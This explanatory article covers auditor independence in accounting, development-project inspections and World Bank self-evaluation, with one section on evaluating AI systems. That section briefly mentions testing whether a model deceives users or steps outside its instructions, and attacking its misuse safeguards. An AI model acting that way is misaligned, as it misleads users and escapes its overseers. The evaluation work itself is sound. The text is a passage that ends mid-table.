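# Independence of auditors from the parties they audit, in development projects and AI systems

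## Who pays an auditor and what independence means

An audit checks what an organisation claims about its own work, or whether that work meets a standard. Accountants audit company accounts, engineers audit finished roads, environmental consultants audit factory emissions, and a few specialist organisations now audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In many of these fields, the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. Accountants have argued for decades about whether the findings of an auditor hired this way deserve trust. Anyone who commissions an assessment of a development project or an AI system faces the same question.

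### The three parties to an audit

The audited party is the organisation whose project, plant, accounts or AI system is being assessed, and the auditor checks its claims. The people who rely on the report, such as lenders, shareholders, a ministry, customers or a factory's neighbours, often have no contract with the auditor. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, explains why they need an auditor. A company's managers prepare the accounts that are supposed to show how well they have performed. This is cheap because the managers need the figures anyway to run the business, but it makes the figures less valuable to everyone else. An outside expert's review restores some of that value.

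Auditing is an unusual trade because auditors sell their work to the party they audit, while other people bear much of the loss when the work is bad. US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to undergo audits by independent outside auditors and to pay for them, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Yet the auditor owes "ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders", as Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in 1984. Moore and colleagues add that without independence, outside auditors would have no reason to exist, since they would only duplicate the company's internal auditors.

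Auditing arrangements differ in how much control the audited party has. In a self-report, the audited party assesses itself, as when a project's managers write its completion report or an AI developer publishes its own test results. In a client-paid third-party audit, the audited party chooses and pays a separate organisation. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat did this under the system that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) set out to reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In a third arrangement, a regulator, lender or research funder appoints and pays the auditor. The words "third-party audit" on a report's cover mean only that the auditor is a separate organisation, so the reader still has to find out who hired it.

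### What an evaluator of an AI system assesses

A road inspector measures width and thickness, but what to audit in an AI system is less obvious, and there are at least four candidates. An evaluator may test a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw, when someone tries hard to get it to. It may study the model's behaviour in use, such as whether it tends to deceive its user or step outside its instructions. It may attack the safeguards meant to prevent misuse, which include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for abuse. And it may review the developer's practices, such as how the company protects a model from theft, who decides on a release, and whether staff follow the company's own safety policy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a sound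 test of a single component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the risk from the company. They also distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation; an AI evaluator may do both.

The four differ in how easily others can repeat the work. A second team can rerun a capability test if it has access to the same version of the model. A review of how a company decided to release that model relies on documents and interviews that only the company can provide, so readers' trust in it has to depend far more on the terms under which the reviewer worked.

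### Five parts of independence

Those terms cover five separate things, and an auditor can be free in some of them and not in others.

- Appointment: who selects the auditor, and who can dismiss it or decline to hire it again?
- Payment: whose money is it, and does the amount, or the prospect of more work, depend on the result?
- Access: who decides which sites, records, staff or versions of a model the auditor sees, and when?
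- Method: who chooses the tests, the sample and the pass mark?
- Publication: who decides whether the report appears, at what time and in what words?

Suppose a charitable foundation pays a university team to test a company's AI model. The team chose the company, wrote the tests and may publish what it likes, but it can use only the product that any customer can buy. The team asks for a version without the safeguards, and the company agrees on the condition that it approves the paper before anyone else reads it. The team now has the access it wanted but can no longer publish freely, although its appointment and funding have not changed. A reader who checked only whether the company had paid the team would miss this loss of independence.

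Brundage and colleagues describe much the same trade-off in practice. Outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to judge risk. Developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have some stake in the demand for audits. Embedding evaluators inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff, is one way to address the access problem, but it doesn't determine who may publish the results.

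Rules on auditor independence often change one part of the relationship between auditor and client but leave a closely related part unchanged. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years but lets the company keep the same audit firm. Moore and colleagues count this among the changes that improve the appearance of independence more than actual independence.

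### Finding a fault and reporting it

Accounting researchers have a standard way to say what a good audit is. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's assessment, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, give her wording in full. As a formula:

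audit quality = (chance of finding a fault) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

The left-hand factor is mostly competence, meaning skill, instruments, time, and enough access to look in the right place. The right-hand factor is independence. An auditor that finds nine faults in ten and reports half of them has a quality of 45 percent, as does one that finds half the faults and reports nine in ten of those. Both serve the people who rely on their reports equally badly, but they need different remedies. Better training would do little for the first auditor, and changing who pays would do little for the second.

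In practice the two factors affect each other. Arruñada points out that an auditor who would rather not report a problem may decide not to look for it, and outsiders then see an incompetent audit. The words about the market's assessment also make quality a belief held by the report's users, and that belief can be wrong. According to Arruñada, a company in financial trouble would most like an auditor who does what the company wants but whom outsiders still believe to be independent.

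Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". That is broader, but it does not separate finding a fault from reporting it, a distinction needed to study the effect of payment. DeAngelo's definition ignores false alarms, so an auditor that declared a fault everywhere would score 100 percent. Arruñada worries about a mild form of this, in which harsh liability rules push auditors into defensive audits, full of reservations they do not really hold.

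### When reporting a fault pays

Take an auditor that has already found a fault. If it reports the fault, there is some chance q that the client will leave because of it, and the auditor will lose V, the value of that client's future business. The expected cost of reporting is q × V. If the auditor stays silent it issues a false pass, a finding of compliance where the truth is violation. There is some chance p that somebody will discover this, and the auditor will then suffer a loss L, made up of lawsuits, fines, perhaps a licence, and other clients. The expected cost of silence is p × L. The auditor therefore gains by reporting only if

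p × L > q × V

Suppose a client is worth V = 100,000 to the auditor, and reporting carries a q = 0.5 chance of losing that client. The expected cost of reporting is then 50,000. If discovery would cost the auditor L = 400,000, the expected cost of silence is p × 400,000, which equals 50,000 when p is 12.5 percent. An auditor who thinks the chance of discovery is lower than that does better financially by keeping quiet. The threshold drops to 5 percent if L is a million, and rises to 37.5 percent if L stays at 400,000 but the client is worth 300,000. If the client has no say in who audits it, q is close to zero, and almost any chance of discovery makes reporting the better choice financially.

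There are reasons to think q and V are often large. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. V can be far more than one year's fee. Arruñada estimates from European data that companies keep an auditor for 30 to 40 years on average. DeAngelo argued that auditors compete for new clients by bidding below cost in the first year and recover the loss later, which they can't do if the client leaves early. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet demonstrated the learning curve her argument depends on.

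V also depends on whether one counts the loss to the firm, the local office or the partner. Using US data for 1996, Reynolds and Francis (2000) found in *Does Size Matter?* that the largest client of each Big Five accounting firm made up less than 0.2 percent of the firm's audited business, measured by clients' sales. The average client made up about 8 percent of the business of the local office that signs the report, and the career of the partner in charge can depend on a single client.

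The inequality describes an auditor who calculates coolly and cares only about money. Many auditors would report a fault even at a financial loss because it is their job. But Moore and colleagues note, from the psychology of risk, that people choosing between a certain loss now and a possible larger one later tend to risk the larger loss. This would push the real threshold above 12.5 percent.

### The case that reputation keeps paid auditors honest

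Defenders of client-paid auditing say that L is much larger than it looks. In DeAngelo's argument, as described by Simunic and Stein, the income an auditor expects from its other clients acts as a "collateral bond" against cheating for one of them. The 400,000 in the example might represent four other clients, worth 100,000 each, who would leave after a scandal. An auditor with only one client has no such bond. If it would lose only that client on discovery, L falls to 100,000 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. By this argument, large firms with many clients should be more independent.

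Arruñada argues that when an auditor passes bad accounts, its honest clients suffer too, because lenders stop trusting the signature they paid for. These clients cannot easily sue, but they can leave or insist on a lower fee. Market participants can also act on suspicions that no court would accept as evidence. He concludes that regulators should mainly support this market discipline, for example by publishing information about auditors, and should be slow to replace it with detailed rules.

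Reynolds and Francis tested whether local audit offices are more lenient with their biggest clients, to keep the fees, or stricter, because a failed audit of a large company would hurt the auditor's reputation more. They studied 2,439 US companies with losses or negative cash flow, of which 224 received a warning from their auditor about their ability to stay in business. Clients that were large relative to the office were more likely to get the warning, which is evidence against the view that auditors are more lenient with clients who pay more. However, the test assumes that auditors treat small clients objectively, so it would not detect leniency toward every paying client. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while it was considering a ban on consulting work by auditors.

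More recent figures also support the defenders. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) judge the accuracy of US audit opinions to be extraordinarily high, and estimate the market value lost around disclosures of material restatements at about 0.025 percent of the average annual total. The head of the US audit regulator had called a 46 percent rate of deficiencies in its inspections "unacceptably high". Both can be true, because a careless audit of sound accounts still ends in a correct opinion. But restatements reveal only the errors that somebody later caught. US auditors also face inspections and the threat of lawsuits, so their accuracy can't be credited to reputation alone.

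### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Moore and colleagues (2006) think that most auditors who slant a finding believe it, unlike the auditors described so far, who knew the truth and decided what to do with it. They call the gradual process "moral seduction". People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine the rest more harshly. They also find it easier to approve someone else's slanted figure than to produce one themselves, and approving the client's figures is an auditor's job. Auditors then become committed to their earlier decisions. In one year the auditor lets through a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year it accepts something just past the edge, because an objection would cast doubt on last year's decision. By the fourth year auditor and client are hiding the history together. Moore and colleagues offer this sequence as a hypothesis about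 how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

If auditors who get things wrong are usually sincere, a search for culprits will mostly fail, because they won't have written anything that shows intent to deceive. At hearings in 2000, the SEC's commissioners looked for an email or memo that proved deliberate corruption, and the industry replied that no one could point to a single tainted audit.

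In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were told that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, the cases were hypothetical, and a parallel difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. However, the auditors had reason to be on their guard against bias, since all had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

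A follow-up experiment used 112 people who were not auditors. Half of them acted as agents, advising either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Whether the agents earned a flat fee, a share of the outcome or a chance of future business made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the form of pay never matters, because there were only 56 agents and they were openly partisan advisers, not auditors. Still, it suggests that a flat fee alone will not remove the bias of an auditor who thinks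 of the audited party as its client.

Researchers also disagree about how much proof to demand before changing the system. Nelson, a critic of the 2006 article, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing is riskier.

### What each account predicts

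If auditors decide according to the inequality, false passes should fall soon after someone starts back-checking their work (remeasuring a sample of the same cases), because p rises. False passes should also fall when the client can no longer dismiss the auditor, because q falls. Neither change would require retraining the auditors, since they already knew the truth.

Unlike deliberate misreporting, unconscious bias should appear even in judgments that the auditor expects no client to see, and it should be worst where the evidence is open to interpretation. A pollution reading or the thickness of a road leaves little to interpret, so a wrong number is probably the result of deliberate misreporting or bad measurement. Bonuses and threats should reduce unconscious bias less than changing whom the auditor works for.

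If the reputation argument is right, auditors whom the audited party picks and pays, especially large ones, should be about as accurate as any others, and having someone else appoint them should improve accuracy little. This prediction holds only if false passes come to light and the audited party wants a report that outsiders believe. A factory that needs a certificate only to satisfy an inspector may not care whether outsiders believe the report, and a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor more business from such clients.

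## Checking a completion report against the finished project

Testing these predictions requires a way to establish the truth without relying on the audited party or its auditor. This is easier for gravel roads than for most things. When a road project ends, the people who ran it write a completion report on what they built and what it cost. Anyone with a shovel and a tape measure can then check how much rock is in the ground. Olken (2007) did this in *Monitoring Corruption*, in an experiment that covered 608 Indonesian villages.

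### Village roads and the reports on them

The roads were part of the Kecamatan Development Project, a national programme that the Indonesian government funded with a World Bank loan. A village typically received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. Villages most often used the money to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel so that people could use it in the rainy season. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road without a contractor.

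The team received the money in three instalments and had to account for its spending at an open village meeting before it could collect the second and third. Of about 2,500 adults, usually only 30 to 50 came, most of them from the village elite. At the end the team filed a report listing the price, quantity and total cost of each material and each kind of labour. The total had to equal the grant, so every report balanced whether or not anyone had stolen money. Any theft had to be hidden in the individual lines, as rock that never arrived, an inflated price, or wages listed for people who had worked unpaid.

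### How Olken measured the missing money

After construction, an engineer and an assistant visited each road and dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at randomly selected spots. They measured how much sand, rock and gravel each hole contained, worked out the volume per square metre, and multiplied it by the road's length and average width. They also measured and sketched the smaller structures built with the road, such as culverts and retaining walls.

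This method undercounts the materials even in a village where nobody stole. Sand blows off trucks, and some of it stays in the hole when the engineers scoop it out. To find out how much normally disappears, Olken's team built four 60-metre test roads in different parts of Java and measured every load while it was still on the truck. Different engineers then measured the finished roads in the usual way, between a week and a year after construction. Olken calls the amount delivered divided by the amount measured a loss ratio. It was 1.00 for sand, 1.20 for rocks and 1.75 for gravel, so for every cubic metre of gravel the engineers found, 1.75 had gone into the road. Some of the gravel had probably slipped between the rocks, where the engineers counted it as sand.

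To estimate prices, surveyors collected three to five quotes for each material, including delivery to the village, from suppliers, truck drivers, quarry workers and recent buyers. Olken used the median quote. A supplier who had colluded with the village team might lie, so Olken used only sources from outside the village, and the surveyors did not mention the road programme until the end of the interview.

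Labour was harder to check because it can't be dug up and measured afterwards. Javanese villagers often work on public projects for free, and a dishonest team can bill the project for their work and keep the money. The surveyors therefore asked workers which tasks had been paid, for how many hours and at what wage. The engineers estimated how much work a road of that size needed from the pace of workers on the test roads, which they reduced by 20 percent because people work faster when someone is watching. Using the programme's official work rates would have hidden a lot of theft. Workers on the test roads were between 50 and 700 percent faster than those rates, depending on the task, so a team could have billed for far more days than the job took without raising suspicion.

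Olken then compared the village's report with the engineers' estimate, item by item, and added up the results:

missing expenditure = ln(reported cost) − ln(actual cost)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small gaps, the difference between two logarithms is close to the percentage difference between the two amounts.

This example uses an invented road, 1,000 metres long and 3 metres wide. All the figures are made up except the loss ratios, which are Olken's. The holes contain on average 12.5 centimetres of rock, 2 of gravel and 7 of sand. Over 3,000 square metres, this makes 375, 60 and 210 cubic metres. Applying the loss ratios gives 450, 105 and 210. The job would take about 850 days of work, and the workers say that 60 percent of it was paid, or 510 days. Every price in the village's report matches the price survey.

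| Item | Village's report | Engineers' estimate | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 600 m³ at $6 = $3,600 | 450 m³ at $6 = $2,700 | $900 |
| Gravel | 150 m³ at $8 = $1,200 | 105 m³ at $8 = $840 | $360 |
| Sand | 250 m³ at $4 = $1,000 | 210 m³ at $4 = $840 | $160 |
| Paid labour | 600 days at $2 = $1,200 | 510 days at $2 = $1,020 | $180 |
| Total | $7,000 | $5,400 | $1,600 |

Missing expenditure is ln(7,000) − ln(5,400) = 0.26, or about 26 percent. This is slightly higher than the plain share of the reported total, which is 23 percent. Without the loss ratios, the engineers' estimate would drop to $4,590 and missing expenditure would rise to 42 percent. The additional 16 percentage points would be ordinary loss, but the village team would be under suspicion for it.

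In the real villages, missing expenditure averaged about 24 percent. Olken warns against taking this figure too literally, because it depends on the loss ratios. For instance, the average falls to 22 percent if sand and gravel are treated as one material. Comparisons between groups of villages are safer, since a mistaken loss ratio shifts every group by about the same amount.

### What the threat of an audit changed

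BPKP, the government's development audit agency, normally audited about 4 percent of these projects. Olken raised this to 100 percent in a randomly selected group of villages. Those villages learned of the audit after the budget was final but before construction began, and they knew that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken randomized by subdistrict because officials in one village might behave differently if they heard that auditors were coming to a neighboring one.

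Two other treatments tried to get ordinary villagers to do the checking. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In some villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting on the project's spending. In others it attached an anonymous comment form to the invitation, collected the forms in sealed boxes, and read out a summary at the meeting. The 608 villages divided as follows:

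| | No extra participation | Invitations | Invitations and comment forms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% chance of audit | 114 | 105 | 106 | 325 |
| Certain audit | 93 | 94 | 96 | 283 |

Knowing that an audit was certain reduced missing expenditure by about eight percentage points. In the table below, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the audits had no effect.

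| Percent missing | About 4% chance of audit | Certain audit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7 | 19.2 | 0.058 |
| Road and smaller works | 29.1 | 19.9 | 0.034 |
| Road materials only | 24.0 | 16.2 | 0.143 |
| Unskilled road labour only | 31.2 | 23.1 | 0.477 |

The estimate is not very precise. For the road alone, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 17 points. When Olken compared only villages in the same district and at the same stage of the programme, the estimate for the road alone fell to 4.8 points, but the estimate that includes the smaller works stayed at 9. Materials and wages each improved by about 8 points, though neither change is statistically significant on its own. Materials account for most of the money saved because they are a much larger part of the budget. Olken estimates that theft fell by about $367 per village in materials and $102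 in wages.

Almost all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. The prices villages reported were, on average, within 2 percent of the market price, with or without an audit. A reviewer comparing receipts with market prices from an office would therefore have found nothing wrong. This is a problem for development banks, which rely on desk reviews.

Olken checked whether the audited villages had simply kept better books or hired better builders. Compared with the original budget, actual spending rose in the audited villages while reported spending hardly changed, though this result is not statistically significant. Better builders should have improved the inexpensive aspects of quality, such as how well the road was compacted, but these did not change.

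### The auditors and the engineers

J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from the research network to which Olken belongs, describes BPKP as an agency "often considered corrupt". The announcement still changed villages' behaviour, though it should have had little effect if they had expected to bribe the auditors cheaply. This suggests that an audit can deter theft even when the auditor is far from ideal, at least if the audited party can't choose, pay or dismiss it. However, the experiment covered only one round of audits. Olken suggests that villages could build relationships with auditors over time, which would make bribery easier, and that rotating the auditors might help.

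The engineers who measured the roads were independent of BPKP. They finished their survey in August 2004, before the final audits in September, and did not share their results with the auditors. Olken could not have relied on the audit reports to measure theft, because an auditor who takes a bribe and an honest auditor who finds a clean project both file a favourable report. A fall in theft would have looked the same in the reports as a rise in bribery. The villages did not know about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived, so they could not prepare the road for it. The World Bank, which had lent the money for the roads, and the British aid ministry funded the research through a trust fund, though this gave nobody an obvious reason to favour the audited villages over the others.

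Because both groups visited the same villages, Olken could also check the auditors' work. BPKP reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages it audited. Most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily ledger correctly, 38 percent had not followed the purchasing rules, and 17 percent lacked enough receipts. Villages with better paperwork scores had less money missing, about 5.5 points less for each standard deviation. But the auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road had no detectable relation to the missing money. Looking at the road evidently did not tell the auditors how much rock was under the surface. Anyone who reads that an auditor "visited the project" should therefore find out what the auditor measured there.

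The paperwork findings also help explain why about 19 percent was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft. The auditors rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution, so village heads had more to fear from voters. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken (2005) found that audits worked best where the head was up for re-election and the race looked close. He estimated that only about 6 percent was missing in audited villages with an election in the next two years.

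### Jobs for relatives, and the limits of village meetings

The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site, but did not check who had been hired. Relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30 percent of households had such work. Officials who could no longer steal rock may have given their relatives jobs instead, or officials who expected an audit may have wanted workers they could trust. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because people with many social ties, who should be just as easy to trust, did not get more of the jobs when an audit was coming. He calls the evidence suggestive, not definitive.

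The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40 percent. With or without comment forms, they reduced total missing expenditure by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, and the true effect may be zero. Invitations without comment forms reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but left missing materials unchanged. Workers who discovered that the team had billed for their unpaid labour could demand the money, but no single villager had much to gain from counting truckloads of rock.

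The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. Missing expenditure on the road fell by 5 to 9 points when schools distributed the forms, but it did not fall when neighbourhood heads did. Comments on the forms the heads distributed were also more favourable. The heads were part of the village government and had probably given the forms to people who would approve of the project. An auditor who interviews only people the audited party suggests has the same problem.

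### Nigerian projects that existed only in the budget

Village roads cost a few thousand dollars each. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2013) used inspections on a much larger scale, covering 4,721 Nigerian federal government projects with a combined budget of about $800 million. Sixty-three ministries and agencies were responsible for the projects, most of which were construction works such as boreholes, buildings, dams and roads.

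Nigeria's Presidency had commissioned the inspections to find out what happened to money freed by debt relief. It recruited engineers and civil society groups through competitive tenders and kept the work outside the civil service, so the agencies under inspection did not choose their inspectors. The teams compared each project with its description in the budget and in its technical document, and had to supply photographs, video or other evidence. The Presidency and the national teams then rechecked random sites and confirmed the original finding every time. This is reassuring, though they were also running the inspections.

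The inspectors found that 38 percent of the projects had never started and only 31 percent were fully complete. Those that had started were about three-quarters finished on average. The share that had never started was 79 percent for dams and 12 percent for roads. It varied even more between agencies, from 11 to 95 percent among the ten with the most projects.

Rasul and Rogger do not treat the 38 percent of projects that never started as evidence of theft. The inspectors could not tell whether the money for those projects had gone back to the treasury unspent or had disappeared. In a survey of civil servants, 64 percent blamed corruption for projects that never started and only 3 percent blamed technical difficulty, but the survey measured only their opinions. The inspectors also worked from the budget, which records what the government meant to build, so an agency whose dam did not exist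 may have said so in its own reports. The Nigerian figures therefore show how misleading a list of funded projects can be, but not how often officials lied about finishing them.

### Philippine flood defences reported as complete

In the Philippines, inspectors started from projects that officials had recorded as finished. After allegations of fraud in flood-control works, the Department of Public Works and Highways (DPWH) said in October 2025 that inspectors had visited more than 8,000 infrastructure projects and that 421 did not exist. These became known as ghost projects, and the figure circulated widely.

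Closer checking did not support the finding that 421 projects were non-existent. SunStar's *DOJ confirms 14 flood control 'ghost' projects* (2026) reports that the acting justice secretary, Fredderick Vida, told a Senate hearing on 19 January 2026 that his department had confirmed only 14 of them as non-existent. Arthur Bisnar, an undersecretary at the DPWH, told the senators that five of the 421 were duplicates and that 337 of the remaining 416 existed, but not at the recorded location. The inspectors had gone to the wrong coordinates and found nothing there. Another DPWH official explained at the hearing that an empty site at the recorded location does not prove that nobody built anything.

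Bisnar's figures leave 79 projects unaccounted for. If none of them exists, about 1 percent of the inspected projects are ghosts; if only the 14 confirmed cases are ghosts, the share is below 0.2 percent. Both figures come from officials speaking at a hearing, not from a published audit, and the count has since changed. Hilotin's *Filipino farmers waited for roads, flood defences that never came* gives up to 472 suspected ghosts, still with 14 confirmed. These percentages can't be compared with Nigeria's 38 percent, because the Nigerian list contained projects the government had planned, while the Philippine list contained projects recorded as built. They also count only projects that don't exist at all, so they would miss a dike built with half the promised concrete.

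The wrong coordinates came from the DPWH itself. The former public works secretary, Manuel Bonoan, told the senators that the records had come from the office of one of his undersecretaries. Whether the errors were careless or deliberate, the inspectors made hundreds of false accusations because they depended on the audited party to tell them where to look. The same dependence could also produce false passes, if an official directs inspectors to a sound dike that belongs to a different contract.

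Some of the alleged ghost projects do seem never to have been built. Hilotin describes farm roads in Davao Occidental province that officials had certified as complete and paid for in full. The agriculture department filed eight complaints, alleging that DPWH officials and contractors had falsified the statements of work and the payment certificates. At one site, where the contract was worth about 12 million pesos, the agriculture secretary said there was a dirt track and "no cement, no steel, nothing". In October 2026 the Ombudsman, who investigates public officials, suspended five DPWH engineers in Bulacan province, as Orcullo (2026) reported in *Ombudsman suspends 5 DPWH Bulacan officials over P188-M ghost projects*.

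DPWH inspectors examined flood-control works in the city of Taguig that were listed as complete, and could not establish that some of them were physically there. The public works secretary, Vince Dizon, nevertheless told a Senate subcommittee that his department had found no ghost projects in the city. According to Daily Tribune's *Lacson* (2026), Senator Ping Lacson accused him of contradicting his own engineers. Dizon's statement may be defensible, because the inspection reports did not say that the works did not exist. But the department was checking its own projects, and its head publicly reported the results.

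### What a field inspection costs and what it misses

A BPKP audit in Olken's experiment cost about $335, a little under 4 percent of the average project. J-PAL puts the cost at $500, which also includes the villagers' time and the economic cost of raising the taxes. Each audit reduced theft by about $468, and Olken estimates a net gain of $245 per village after counting the longer life of a better-built road. These figures are for the ordinary government audit. A research grant paid separately for digging ten holes in every road and surveying prices and wages.

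Inspecting a random sample of projects saves money. Olken thinks a 25 or 50 percent chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit, since cost rises in proportion to the number of audits while deterrence may level off, but he did not test this. Cheap screening can also help decide where to send inspectors. In Taguig, the DPWH used image-matching software on 15,523 photographs that contractors had submitted with their bills, and flagged 1,079 pairs as suspiciously alike. Similar photographs are a good reason to visit a site, but they don't prove fraud, because one stretch of river wall looks much like another.

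Much of what a project pays for ends up out of sight. To measure the rock in a gravel road, the engineers had to dig through the surface. Some villages had since covered their road with asphalt and refused to let anyone break it. Olken lost about 12 percent of his sample to these refusals, roads that surveyors could not locate correctly, partial repairs of older roads, and reports that combined the road with a school or other building. The losses were no more common in audited villages than in others, so they probably did not distort the comparison. In an ordinary inspection, though, a refusal to open up the work should itself count as a finding. The best time to check foundations or buried pipes is before the builders cover them, so the inspector has to be there during construction.

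The date of a visit affects the result in other ways. Nigerian inspectors came about 18 months after each project was approved in the budget. This was a fair test because all the projects had 12-month schedules, but a borehole that opened in the twentieth month was still recorded as unfinished. If inspectors wait too long, weather and traffic remove some of the evidence, and a badly built dike that has washed away looks much like one that was never built.

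Measurement error matters most when someone wants to act against a particular village. Missing expenditure in Olken's data averaged 24 percent, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Some of that spread reflects real differences in honesty, and some is measurement error from uneven roads, confused workers and slightly different habits among the twelve engineering teams. The error largely averages out across hundreds of villages. For a single road, a figure of 30 percent would justify a closer look at the accounts but would be weak evidence for a prosecution.

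Measuring what was built, however accurately, does not show whether the project did any good. In August 2026 Dizon inspected coastal dikes in Paombong, Bulacan. They existed, but Daily Tribune's *DPWH checks ghost flood control projects in Paombong and Hagonoy* (2026) describes them as inland dikes built facing the open sea, where waves broke through. An inspector who checked only the length and volume of concrete could have passed them. Olken measured the roads within months of their completion, so his estimate of their benefits relies on an earlier evaluation and on engineers' views about how quickly a thin road wears out. Finding out whether a road raised farmers' incomes would require surveying households, preferably also in similar villages that did not get a road.

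## How development banks review their own completion reports

Development banks finance hundreds of projects at a time, and sending engineers to inspect them all on site would be expensive. The World Bank relies mostly on written reports instead. Its staff write a completion report assessing each project when it ends. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), an office inside the World Bank Group that reports to the Board, then checks the report and gives the project its own rating. Other development agencies have adapted parts of this system.

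### From completion report to published rating

World Bank staff write an Implementation Completion and Results Report for every project the Bank finances. In it, they describe what the project was supposed to achieve, what it achieved and what it cost, and they rate the outcome themselves. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Report on Self-Evaluation Systems (ROSES 2016)* (2015) puts the cost of each report at about $35,000 and cites evidence that consultants write many of them. The Bank sends the finished report to its Board and publishes it.

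IEG then carries out a desk review of every completion report it receives. It completed 307 of these reviews in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025, according to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025). That was up from 240 in fiscal 2022, and its *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* forecasts 315 for fiscal 2027.

Under the Independent Evaluation Group's manual for reviewers (IEG, 2024), an IEG coordinator assigns the reviewer, and the project team has no say in the choice. The reviewer reads the loan agreement, the original project plan, the Bank's strategy for the country and the completion report, then drafts a review and interviews the Bank employee who last led the project. A senior evaluator reads the same documents and challenges the draft. The Bank's regional director has ten working days to comment and may invite the borrower to comment too. New evidence or a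 compelling new argument can change the rating, but repeating points already in the completion report should not. IEG makes the final decision and publishes the review.

### How IEG rates a project

Staff and IEG rate the outcome on the same six-point scale.

| Points | Outcome rating | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Highly satisfactory | None |
| 5 | Satisfactory | Minor |
| 4 | Moderately satisfactory | Moderate |
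| 3 | Moderately unsatisfactory | Significant |
| 2 | Unsatisfactory | Major |
| 1 | Highly unsatisfactory | Severe |

The line between 4 and 3 matters most because the usual success rate is the share of projects that score 4 or more. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a shortcoming is "moderate" or "significant", so IEG derives the rating from three narrower scores: relevance (did the objectives fit the country's needs and strategy?), efficacy (did the project achieve them?) and efficiency (was the money well used?). Each is rated high, substantial, modest or negligible. A project with substantial relevance and efficacy but modest efficiency gets a 4. A project with only modest efficacy gets at most a 3, whatever its other two scores.

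Under the manual, reviewers must take the objectives from the loan agreement and not rely on the wording in the completion report. This stops a team from substituting an easier goal for the one it agreed to. But the Bank and the borrowing government negotiated that agreement, so the audited party helped set the objectives it is judged against. If IEG thinks the objectives were too easy, it can lower the relevance score.

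Teams may also formally revise the objectives halfway through. IEG then rates the whole project against each version and weights the results by how much of the loan the Bank had paid out under it. The manual gives the example of a skills project in Rwanda, which scored 3 against its original objectives and 4 against two later versions. The Bank had paid out only 9.9 percent of the money before the first revision:

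0.099 × 3 + 0.702 × 4 + 0.199 × 4 = 3.9, which rounds to 4

If the team had waited until 60 percent of the money had been spent, the rating would have been 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, which rounds to 3. A team that recognises a problem early can therefore change course with little harm to its rating, but it would gain almost nothing by lowering its targets just before the end.

### The disconnect between staff and IEG ratings

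The World Bank calls a gap between the staff's rating and IEG's a "disconnect". For a group of projects, one can calculate a net figure:

net disconnect = share that staff rate 4 or more − share that IEG rates 4 or more

Take 20 invented projects:

| Staff rating | IEG rating | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4 or more | 13 |
| 4 or more | 3 or less | 4 |
| 3 or less | 4 or more | 1 |
| 3 or less | 3 or less | 2 |

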